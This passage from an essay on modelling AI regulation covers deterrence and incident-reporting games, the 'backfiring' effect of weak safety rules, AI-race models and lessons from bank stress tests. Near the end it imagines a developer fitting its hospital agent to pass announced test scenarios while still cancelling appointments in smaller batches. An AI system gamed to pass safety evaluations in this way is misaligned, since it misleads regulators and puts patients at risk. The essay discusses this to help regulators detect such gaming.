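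The law could instead fix the method and the dates on which the regulator must re-estimate the numbers, and require it to publish the model and data each time. Companies would find it harder to predict their future requirements, and predictability was one reason for OFHEO's approach, but outsiders could still check the calculation. The dates matter because OFHEO had the power to update its model and did not use it. Waiting until forecasts are visibly wrong would also be risky, because OFHEO's forecast errors were fairly small until 2006, while a model re-estimated every quarter would have shown expected defaults rising from 2005. AI agents change faster than mortgages, so even an annual update could be too slow. The test should also include the hospitals that Brackwater expects to sign up before the next test, with a high and a low estimate if nobody can agree on a single figure.

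## Models of developers who adapt to the rule

OFHEO's test went wrong partly because borrowers' behaviour changed while the numbers in its model stayed the same. A rule can itself change behaviour, because firms respond to it. In the examples so far, Brackwater and its competitors reported incidents at fixed rates regardless of the rule. A simulation built that way will mislead a regulator about any rule strong enough to affect what firms do.

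### Why fixed firms mislead

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship measured under one policy may fail under another, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose that under a voluntary scheme without penalties, AI firms report 80% of the incidents they judge reportable. A regulator puts 0.8 into its model and tests a rule that fines firms $1 million per reported incident. The model predicts as many reports as before, with a fine for each. But firms chose to report 80% of incidents when reporting was free, so that figure is weak evidence of what they would do when each report costs $1 million.

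Goodhart's law, a related idea named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people. For example, if hospital agents cause fewer incidents when they ask a clerk before cancelling an appointment, the regulator might require them to ask before 95% of cancellations. Brackwater could then add a pop-up box, which busy clerks would learn to click away. Its agent would meet the target and cause as many incidents as before. Banks that calculate their own risks for a regulator face a similar temptation.

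Modellers can give each firm a goal, usually profit, and work out what it would do under each rule. The results then depend on whether the goal is right, but the simulated firms can react to the rule.

### When a fine deters

The simplest model of this kind is the inspection game. Suppose Brackwater can save c by skipping a safety test, and the regulator catches a firm that skips it with probability p and imposes a fine F. Skipping the test costs pF on average, so a firm that cares only about money complies when

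pF > c.

Suppose the test costs $200,000 and the fine is $1 million. If p is 0.24, the expected fine is $240,000, so Brackwater runs the test. If p drops to 0.15, the expected fine falls to $150,000, so Brackwater skips it. The regulator could restore compliance by raising the fine above $1.33 million.

This remedy has a limit, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If p is only 0.02, the fine has to exceed $10 million. A start-up with $5 million risks only $100,000 on average, so it skips the test however large the official fine is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies this problem by modelling a developer who chooses how novel an algorithm to build. More novelty brings more benefit but also more uncertainty about harm. In the model, making the developer pay for all harm gives the best result for society, unless the law limits the developer's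 liability. Requiring official approval before release is not enough, because developers still have a reason to build algorithms that are too risky. Combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best result even when liability is limited, if testing is cheap.

The regulator may adapt too. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and always reveals a skipped test, and finding a violation is worth $500,000 to the regulator. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of firms skip the test. When nearly everyone complies, the regulator stops inspecting, and firms start skipping again. In equilibrium, 10% of firms skip the test and the regulator inspects 20% of the time, which makes the expected fine equal to the $200,000 a firm saves by skipping. Doubling the fine halves the inspections and leaves violations at 10%. If the regulator instead commits to a fixed inspection rate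 in advance, a larger fine does deter violations.

### How a larger fine can reduce reports

The inspection game assumes that the regulator does the detecting, but an AI regulator often depends on the firm to report incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI itself disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Suppose Brackwater has noticed an incident. If it files a report, it pays the fine F. If it stays silent, somebody else reveals the incident with probability d, and Brackwater pays F plus an extra penalty S for hiding it. It reports when

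F < d(F + S).

The table sets d at 0.3.

| Fine for the incident | Extra penalty for hiding it | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Brackwater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1 million | $300,000 | $390,000 | Report |
| $600,000 | $1 million | $600,000 | $480,000 | Stay silent |
| $600,000 | $2 million | $600,000 | $780,000 | Report |

If firms like Brackwater notice ten incidents a year, doubling the fine cuts their reports from ten to zero, and the regulator hears of only three incidents, all from other people. A simulation with a fixed reporting rate would still show ten reports. The larger fine may prevent some incidents, because the average penalty per incident rises from $300,000 to $480,000, but the regulator can no longer tell whether it does.

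Doubling the penalty for hiding an incident restores reporting, as would a lower fine for firms that report promptly. Both remedies depend on outside detection. If d falls from 0.3 to 0.1, silence costs $130,000 on average in the first row, and Brackwater stays silent even at the lower fine. Real firms also worry about their reputations and their employees' consciences, so this calculation shows a possible outcome and doesn't predict what most firms would do.

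### A weak rule that makes AI less safe

Rules can also change the behaviour of firms they don't apply to. Brackwater builds its agent on a general-purpose model from a supplier, and both firms can spend money on safety. The supplier can train the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in emails, and Brackwater can add filters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both of these firms.

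In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The supplier moves first and brings the product to level x, at a cost of x². Brackwater then raises it to level y, at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns y, because customers pay for safety, and in this example the firms split the revenue equally. Their profits are

- supplier: y/2 − x²
- Brackwater: y/2 − (y − x)².

The backfiring effect follows in a few steps:

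1. Without a rule, each extra unit of safety earns Brackwater half a unit of revenue. Its costs rise faster than that once it has added 0.25, so it stops there. The supplier makes the same calculation and also provides 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each firm makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.
2. The regulator now requires Brackwater to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.45. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it.
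3. The supplier realises that Brackwater must reach 0.45 from any starting point. If the supplier does nothing, Brackwater has to do all the work, and makes 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225. That is barely worthwhile, but better than quitting.
4. The supplier makes 0.225 without spending anything, which beats 0.1875. It therefore does nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the supplier's share of the revenue is too small to make free-riding pay. Above 0.5, Brackwater would lose money if it did all the work, so the supplier has to contribute enough to keep Brackwater in business.

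| Rule | Supplier's contribution | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Brackwater's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Brackwater must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Brackwater must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 and Brackwater 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the last rule, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. They could not reach this result through a promise alone. Once the supplier has provided 0.5, Brackwater earns 0.25 if it adds the promised 0.5, but 0.31 if it adds only 0.25. The supplier foresees this and so does not provide 0.5. A rule that binds both firms lets each invest without fearing that the other will hold back.

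The table also shows that a strict rule on Brackwater alone would double safety. But the supplier would take all the profit, which in practice might drive specialists out of the market.

Laufer and colleagues also analyse a version in which firms invest in both safety and performance. If costs rise with the square of effort, and both firms would invest in both without a rule, then there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires. A weak rule on both firms can also backfire, but a rule on the supplier alone never does. The result that both firms gain also requires that work on safety neither raises nor lowers the cost of performance too much.

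The size of the effect is much less certain. With an equal split, safety can fall by as much as a quarter. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, the firms renegotiate their shares after hearing about the rule, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, a 2% fall that nobody would notice in a real product.

Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they show the effect exists but not how large it generally is. They focus on a single specialist and leave open what happens when several specialists or suppliers compete. They also mention evidence that adapting an AI model can damage the safety its maker built in, whereas in their own model a specialist can only add to it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer adds that the model does not measure any existing law.

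Existing laws don't closely match the dangerous case. The EU's AI Act places duties on both general-purpose developers and the companies that build applications, while California, New York and Illinois regulate the makers of frontier models. The result matters more for a rule that covers only, say, hospitals' software suppliers. Even then, to tell whether a minimum is weak, a regulator needs to know how safe the product would have been without the rule.

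The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. If Brackwater could expect to escape punishment three times out of four for ignoring the rule, the supplier could not count on Brackwater to make up the difference. Combining the two models would be a sensible next step for anyone simulating a real draft.

### Firms that copy one another

Laufer's firms calculate the best response to a rule. In evolutionary models, firms copy whichever competitors do well. A common formula gives the chance that a firm earning f₂ adopts the strategy of a firm earning f₁ as

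1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₁ − f₂))),

where β measures how strongly profits influence copying. If both firms earn the same, the chance is 50%. If β is 1 and the other firm earns 2 more, it is 88%. The modeller then calculates which strategies become common after many rounds of copying and occasional random changes.

Research on AI races with this method began with Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race for a large prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster and loses everything. If s is 1.5 and the race is short, the model has three zones:

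- When the risk is below 33%, firms do better on average if everyone is unsafe, because 1.5 × (1 − p_r) is greater than 1.
- When the risk is between 33% and 78%, firms would do better if everyone were safe. But a safe firm loses to an unsafe one, so copying spreads unsafe behaviour.
- When the risk is above 78%, unsafe firms fail so often that safe behaviour spreads without regulation.

Regulation therefore helps only in the middle zone, because it has no effect at high risk and slows useful innovation at low risk. The overview *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise warns that sanctioning every unsafe developer can amount to over-regulation in a short race.

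A regulator should be wary of that conclusion, because "better" here means a higher average payoff for the racing developers. Han and colleagues found that the zones stay the same when a disaster also hurts the other racers, but a regulator that also counts harm to hospital patients would want safe behaviour at lower levels of risk.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators, which governments license and AI companies must hire. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe behaviour, and firms see its choice before making their own. Paying regulators a bounty for every unsafe firm they catch fails to motivate this investment. Suppose the tools cost 1 unit per firm. If firms behave safely whenever they see good tools, a regulator that buys them catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit per firm. Regulators therefore stop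 buying the tools, and firms become unsafe.

Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a regulator with good tools makes 2 − 1 = 1, while one without them misses unsafe firms and gets nothing. The scheme works only if the government can discover those misses by itself. California would face this problem when deciding how to reward the independent organisations that will verify AI systems under its new framework.

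### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models give other people a part in enforcement. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) looks at publicity. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) look at users, who can either trust a product or check it at some cost.

Suppose that in their model each round of use is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 1, and the fine for an unsafe product is 0.5. If users trust developers without checking, an unsafe developer makes 3.5 a round and a safe one makes 3. A user who checks abandons an unsafe product after the first round, which cuts the unsafe developer's average over ten rounds to 0.35 and makes safety the more profitable choice. But once every developer is safe, checking is wasted effort, so users stop checking and unsafe products return.

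A fine above 1 breaks this cycle, because an unsafe developer then makes less than a safe one even when users are trusting. The fine is not enough if users distrust every developer, since a safe developer then spends 1 on safety and sells nothing. Affordable checks let users find out which developers are safe. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. However, their model leaves out the detection chain, because the fine falls on every unsafe developer whose product somebody uses.

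Economists have also returned to AI races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two models from the same year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms share the risk of a disaster, and keeping to a safe pace becomes harder when they can hide their capabilities from each other. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed.

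*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to estimate the size of the pressure to race, which most of this work does not do. It divides that pressure into impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster does to others, and competition for the prize, and calculates each part for a period of very rapid AI progress. These estimates help show which part matters most under the stated assumptions, but they can't be more reliable than the assumed course of that period, which nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

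### An experiment with people

Most of these papers contain no data on how people behave. An exception is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played a version of the 2019 race online.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything. That risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For example, with a maximum of 60%, someone who chose it in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

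The planned comparison, between 60% and 90%, was a good test of the theory. In the researchers' analysis of a simplified version of the game, opening with an unsafe move is an equilibrium strategy at 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium is to open safely and then copy the rival. Participants' choices did not differ significantly between the two, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

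Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied unsafe rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses, and they caution against interpreting the results as causal.

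They also fitted an evolutionary model that reproduces the overall pattern. The best fit used a β of 0.01, at which a lead of 10 points raises the chance of copying from 50% to only 52.5%. At their reference β of 2, the same lead would make copying almost certain. Since they chose the value after seeing the data, the fit does not test the model, but it suggests that simulations in which firms respond sharply to every change in profit may exaggerate the effect of a rule.

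The experiment had no regulator, fine or reporting duty, and the participants were not running companies, so it can't show how a developer would respond to a law. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in the same kind of race, so it can't show this either. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the question of which regulations best align firms' competitive goals with safety as one for future research.

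Regulators could test some of the predictions on real firms. If a new rule covers only hospital software, an independent laboratory could run the same safety tests on general-purpose models and on the finished hospital agents, before and after the rule. The backfiring model predicts that the suppliers' models will lose more points than the specialists add. To test the effect of fines, a regulator could raise them in one sector first and audit a random sample of agents' records there. If firms report fewer incidents but auditors find as many as before, the larger fine has discouraged reporting. If both numbers fall, the fine has probably made firms safer.

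## Bank stress tests since 2009: forecasts, gaming and disclosure

Banks have had more practice than any other industry at adapting to a regulator's simulations. Within months of taking over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US government was running a new stress test to calm a panic. Regulators in America and Europe have tested large banks regularly since, and researchers have compared the results with what happened next.

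### The American test of 2009

By early 2009 investors no longer knew which large American banks were close to insolvency. The banks held such complex mortgage investments that they could not give a credible account of their own losses, so investors assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, responded with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time and later became a Fed governor, describes the program in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*.

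Regulators chose the 19 institutions they considered most important to the financial system. They wrote a scenario with a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected and another steep fall in house prices. They then estimated loss rates for each type of loan, checked the banks' data and assumptions, and calculated how much capital each bank would need to survive and keep lending. In May 2009 they published the results for each bank. Ten of the 19 were short of capital, by $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise it. Nine found private money by the deadline, while the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, turned to the government for capital.

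The scenario was not especially extreme. It put average unemployment in 2009 at 8.9%, below the actual figure of 9.3%. The test was credible partly because investors could examine each bank's projected losses, and partly because regulators found more than half the banks short of capital. Public money probably mattered at least as much. Congress had already created a $700 billion rescue fund, and a government agency was guaranteeing banks' borrowing, so a bank that fell short could still get the capital it needed. Without that support, the announcement could have started runs on all ten banks that fell short. *Back-testing European stress tests* (Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, 2017) cites a theoretical model in which a government with money to support its banks can run a more informative test.

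Barr agrees that the public backstop "played a big role". It is hard to say how much the test added, because the Fed was also lending heavily and the recession ended that summer.

It also helped that SCAP set its capital requirement as a dollar amount. A bank can meet a minimum ratio of capital to assets by lending less (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2014, *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*). If many banks do this at once, it can deepen a crisis.

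### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

In July 2010 European supervisors announced that seven of 91 banks had failed a stress test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion international rescue, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In March 2011 a stricter test by the Irish central bank found that four banks needed another €24 billion, more than half of it for Allied Irish Banks.

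The European Banking Authority (EBA), a new EU agency, coordinated the next test, which covered 90 banks. On 15 July 2011 it reported that 20 of them would fall below the required capital ratio of 5%, by €26.8 billion in total. Counting capital that banks had raised earlier that year reduced the shortfall to €2.5 billion. Less than five months later the EBA told banks to make up a shortfall of €115 billion, after raising the required ratio to 9% and adding a buffer against losses on government bonds.

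Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the July 2011 stress test with €7.9 billion more capital than it needed. In October it became the first bank that governments bailed out in the European debt crisis. Belgium bought the bank's Belgian subsidiary for €4 billion, and three countries guaranteed up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia lost €11.6 billion that year and needed a further €5.5 billion in November 2012.

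European supervisors had no common fund for rescuing banks. A national supervisor that exposed a large bank's weakness might have left its own government with a bill it could not pay, so it had a reason to be lenient.

### Sound losses, faulty capital rule

Acharya and colleagues examined the projected losses separately from the capital requirement, and concluded that the main fault lay in the requirement.

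In the 2011 test, a bank needed capital worth 5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Under the original international rules, a €100 loan to a company counted as €100, a mortgage as €50 and many government bonds as nothing. Later rules let banks use their own models to set many of the weights. A bank that held mostly government bonds could therefore appear to need very little capital just as investors were starting to doubt that governments would repay.

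Acharya and colleagues compared the official results with a market-based measure, the capital a bank would need to raise if world share prices fell by 40% in six months:

shortfall = kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)M.

Here D is the bank's debt, M the market value of its shares, L the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis, and k the required ratio, which they set at 5.5% for European banks. A bank with €400 billion of debt and €10 billion of shares that would lose half their value in the crisis has a shortfall of 22 − 4.7 = €17.3 billion. The formula contains no risk weights.

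Their figures for Dexia in mid-2011 show how much the choice of requirement mattered:

| Requirement | Dexia's position |
|---|---|
| 5% of risk-weighted assets (the actual rule) | €7.9 billion surplus |
| 9% of risk-weighted assets | €2 billion surplus |
| 5.5% of total assets | €9.5 billion shortfall |
| Market-based measure | €26 billion shortfall |

The first three rows use the same projected losses, which imply that Dexia would have ended the scenario with about €15 billion of capital and €450 billion of assets. The actual rule counted only about a third of those assets, so the bank would have passed even if the required ratio had been much higher, at 9%.

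Other banks with the largest surpluses in the EBA's test also tended to have the largest shortfalls on the market-based measure. The rank correlation between the two sets of shortfalls was −0.79. When Acharya and colleagues replaced risk-weighted assets with total assets, the correlation became +0.68, and the combined shortfall of 53 banks rose from €1.2 billion to €390 billion.

The evidence that projected losses were sound is more mixed. Acharya and colleagues compared them with the fall in each bank's market value in the second half of 2011, when the main index of euro-area shares dropped by about 21%. Among the 15 largest banks, the EBA's projected losses predicted the ranking of real losses better than the market-based measure did. Across all the banks, size alone predicted the ranking almost as well as the market-based measure, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.83. Projected profits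 were a serious weakness. Subtracting them from projected losses made the forecast worse, because many banks projected to stay profitable in the scenario suffered the largest losses.

The market-based measure is also an imperfect benchmark. It put Crédit Agricole's shortfall at €88 billion, but the bank lost €6.5 billion in 2012 and survived. The measure also depends heavily on a bank's total debt, so it was bound to agree better with a rule based on total assets than with one based on risk weights. Dexia and the EBA's own decision to add a buffer for government bonds are stronger evidence against the risk weights.

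### Checking forecasts when the scenario never happens

Stress tests are hard to backtest because the adverse scenario usually doesn't occur. Camara and colleagues got around this with the EBA's 2014 test, in which each bank projected its loan losses for three years under an expected scenario and an adverse one, separately for each main country where it lent. They used these pairs of projections to work out how strongly each bank expected its losses to react to the economy. They then calculated the losses this implied for the growth, inflation and unemployment that actually followed, and compared them with the losses in the banks' accounts.

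In simplified form, their model is

log(l / (1 − l)) = α + βθy,

where l is the loss rate, y an index of economic conditions, θ the sensitivity of loans in a particular country, and α and β describe the individual bank. Suppose a bank projects losses of 0.6% if the economy grows by 2%, and 1% if it shrinks by 1%. If growth turns out to be 1%, the model predicts losses of about 0.71%, and that is the number to check.

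The 2014 test passed this check. Predicted losses were close to actual losses on average. The model explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from the expected scenario in 2014, and 21% in 2015. Share prices also supported the result, because when countries published surprising economic figures, shares fell further at banks that the model predicted would lose more. Camara and colleagues found no sign that the test had favoured large or state-owned banks, or that the scenarios were gentler for countries with weak banks.

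Researchers found that banks in countries with weaker banking systems, notably Italy, tended to underestimate their losses. The bias was modest but statistically significant. This is a problem because supervisors most need accurate information about these banks.

The 2011 test did much worse. Its expected scenario was too optimistic, and banks' answers about the adverse scenario added little to the forecast. Camara and colleagues attribute the later improvement to closer checks by the European Central Bank and to the rescue arrangements that Europe had partly built by 2014. The difference may also partly reflect less detailed data for 2011, because banks had not published their losses by country.

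The good result doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold in a severe recession, because growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly higher than in the expected scenario and unemployment was lower. The backtest also left out 32 banks that were restructuring after government rescues.

### Banks that changed their own models

In the European tests, each bank runs its own loss model and supervisors review the results. Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, used the same method to reconstruct the models of 50 banks in the 2014 and 2016 tests. They then used each year's models to predict losses for the other year. The table gives total loan losses in the adverse scenario.

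| | Loans and scenario of 2014 | Loans and scenario of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| Banks' 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

In each year's test, the models banks used that year projected lower losses than the other year's models did. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in the 2016 test would have been about a third higher. Part of this pattern could be a statistical effect, because such models tend to overestimate total losses under conditions they were not fitted to.

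The comparison between individual banks is harder to explain away. Niepmann and Stebunovs calculated how much each bank's projected losses would have changed between the tests if its model had stayed the same. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks facing the largest increases. When one bank faced an increase 10% larger than another's, its model changes typically offset about 8%. On average, the changes between 2014 and 2016 reduced banks' projected losses by an amount equal to 2.8% of their core capital, and by 12% for the 20 banks that benefited most.

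The banks could not have adjusted their loans to suit the scenario, because the EBA measured the loans on 31 December and did not publish the scenario until the following February. Changes in the share of bad loans did not explain the new models either. Banks with more freedom to design their own risk models made larger reductions, and supervisors had reviewed all the results before publication.

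Overall, the 2016 models predicted real losses about as well as the earlier ones. But banks whose models had been relatively realistic lowered their loss projections, while others raised theirs. A supervisor who checked only average accuracy would have missed this pattern. Investors seem to have noticed it. When the results came out, share prices rose at the banks that had gained most from new models, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements and did not think the banks had become safer.

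### Silicon Valley Bank

The Fed uses its own models to project most losses, which makes this kind of adjustment harder. But it still has to choose which banks to test and which dangers to simulate.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. It had never taken the Fed's stress test. A 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules had loosened requirements for banks of its size, which then took the test only every two years. The bank had grown quickly and would have taken its first test in 2024.

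The bank might well have passed the Fed's stress test. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, a deep recession pushed interest rates down, which would have made those bonds more valuable. The Fed added a scenario with higher inflation in 2023, but applied it only to the trading portfolios of the largest banks. The test also measured capital, so it could not show whether a bank had enough cash to survive a run.

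Barr led the official review, which the Fed published on 28 April 2023. It blamed the bank's managers, and also Fed supervisors, who had underestimated the problems and been slow to act on those they found. The review argued that the looser rules had made supervision less effective, and that stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. It also found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of dealing with the risk.

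The Fed was investigating itself, so its conclusions about its own rules deserve some caution. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), the Fed has since begun an additional review. Meanwhile, it has run several more scenarios, including one that combined inflation with a stagnant economy, without using them to set capital requirements. A wider range of scenarios would have had a better chance of exposing Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses, if the Fed had tested the bank.

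### Should banks see the test in advance?

In 2020 the Fed tied its test to capital requirements. Each bank now has a "stress capital buffer", equal to the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls by three percentage points and its planned dividends equal half a point, the buffer is 3.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each tenth of a point adds $1 billion to the capital requirement, so the details of the Fed's models became very valuable to banks.

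Banks' trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its stress-test models and scenarios and let the public comment on them. The Fed had announced earlier that month that it would do so, and it published detailed proposals in October 2025.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for the proposals. She said that banks had to meet requirements that changed sharply from year to year and came from models they could not fully inspect, with no meaningful way to appeal. She added that publishing the models would treat banks fairly, help them plan, and let outsiders find mistakes. Secrecy can also hide a regulator's bias. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Fed appeared to have adjusted published results upwards for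 large banks and downwards for poorly capitalised ones.

Barr (2025), in a dissent with the same title, listed ten objections. Several concern gaming. If banks know which assets' risk a model underestimates, they can buy those assets, and if many banks do so, the whole system becomes exposed to the same error. Others concern the process. Annual consultation would make the models slow to change, as OFHEO's had been. Banks would complain about every assumption that raised their requirements but not about those that were too lenient, so the test would gradually weaken. The Fed also could not take back a model once it had published it.

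Barr's best example of gaming is the "macro hedge", which some banks used in the late 2010s. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion in the Fed's scenario. It buys short-term contracts that pay $3 billion in a severe recession, which are cheap because investors consider such a recession very unlikely. Its loss in the test falls to $7 billion. In a real downturn, the contracts would expire and renewing them would be extremely expensive, so the bank would have little lasting protection. Barr says such hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars before supervisors intervened.

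Banks did this while the Fed still kept most details of its models secret, so the episode is evidence that they will game a test but not that publication would make the problem much worse. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calls such concerns "misplaced or significantly overstated". The majority on the House Financial Services Committee went further, arguing in a statement that if publication improved banks' results without making them safer, the models themselves must have material weaknesses. Every model does have weaknesses, but publication helps only if the regulator corrects them faster than banks exploit them. OFHEO was slow to correct even the errors in formulas it had published.

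The two sides also disagreed about severity. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that its changes would not materially alter total capital requirements. Barr calculated that three of the new models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised, and doubted that changes elsewhere would offset this for long. One replacement model relied on banks' own estimates of their income and expenses, which would reward banks for being optimistic.

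In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models the public had reviewed. The final scenarios for that year's test of 32 banks were close to the October drafts (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks*, 2026). Barr objected that the frozen buffers were out of date and that recent model changes had made the test milder (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). In June the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). This result is consistent with Barr's objection, though healthier banks or a milder scenario could also explain it.

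On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main changes. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results, if it has both. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in requirements.

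Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its buffer changes from (x₁ + x₂)/2 to (x₂ + x₃)/2, a difference of (x₃ − x₁)/2. When results vary independently from year to year, this is typically half as large as the change would be without averaging. The drawback of averaging is that when a bank suddenly becomes riskier, its buffer rises by only half the full amount in the first year.

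Bowman has the better argument about binding capital requirements, because a bank should be able to find out why it must hold another $1 billion and to challenge a mistake. Barr is more convincing about the value of surprise. To preserve it, he proposes that the Fed set capital requirements by an ordinary public rule and use stress tests mainly to find weaknesses, with varied scenarios that it need not publish beforehand. He concedes that requirements would then fit individual banks less closely. Even with secrecy, the tests had not been very unpredictable. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research showing that banks' projected losses in the American tests of 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could guess much of its next result from its last one.

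Nobody has yet measured how much gaming the new rules will cause. The first buffers based on the published models are due in 2027, and researchers could then check whether banks have moved into assets for which those models project low losses.

### Should AI developers see the scenarios?

An AI regulator that tests products will face the same choice. Suppose it announces that it will test Brackwater's hospital agent by telling the agent to clear a backlog. Brackwater adds a filter that blocks any batch of more than 300 cancellations. The agent passes the test, but later cancels 400 appointments in two batches of 200. A developer may also gain an advantage without meaning to, because scenarios published on the web can end up in the text used to train its next model.

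A regulator should decide whether to publish its scenarios based on how it will use the results. If it is using invented incidents to test the wording of a draft rule, no firm passes or fails, and it should publish the incidents once the drafters have finished so that outsiders can suggest cases it missed. If the result determines whether Brackwater may sell its agent, the regulator should publish the standard, the scoring method and the scenarios from earlier years, but hold back the current ones. After the test, Brackwater could see the scenarios it failed and appeal to an independent reviewer. This would meet much of Bowman's concern about fairness, but the regulator would have to write new scenarios every year.

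The regulator can also measure gaming by publishing only some of its scenarios. Suppose it writes 200 of similar difficulty, publishes 100 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. In the first year, before Brackwater has seen any of them, its agent passes 88 in each group. A year later it passes 99 of the published scenarios and 89 of the secret ones. The gap is too large to be chance, and suggests that Brackwater has mostly learned the published scenarios. If both scores had risen to 99, the agent would probably have become safer. The secret scenarios remain useful only while they stay secret, and a developer that runs the test on its own computers will see them.

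In the European tests, the EBA recorded banks' loans before it published the scenario. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to submit a fixed version of its agent before seeing the scenario, but it would then have to check that customers receive the same version. If developers use their own models to predict incidents, the regulator should also run last year's model on this year's data and ask for an explanation when the new model predicts far fewer incidents. The regulator can check the forecasts without waiting for a disaster. Brackwater could predict its incidents for 100 million tasks and for 300 million, and if its agents carry out 150 million, the regulator can compare the actual number of incidents with a value interpolated between the two predictions.

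The regulator also needs something like the public money behind SCAP. If 500 hospitals have no way to manage appointments without Brackwater's agent, failing the agent in a test would disrupt care at all of them, and officials would be under pressure to pass it. A tested backup system, or staff who can take over the work, would make it easier to publish an honest result.

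## Agent-based policy models and what happened afterwards

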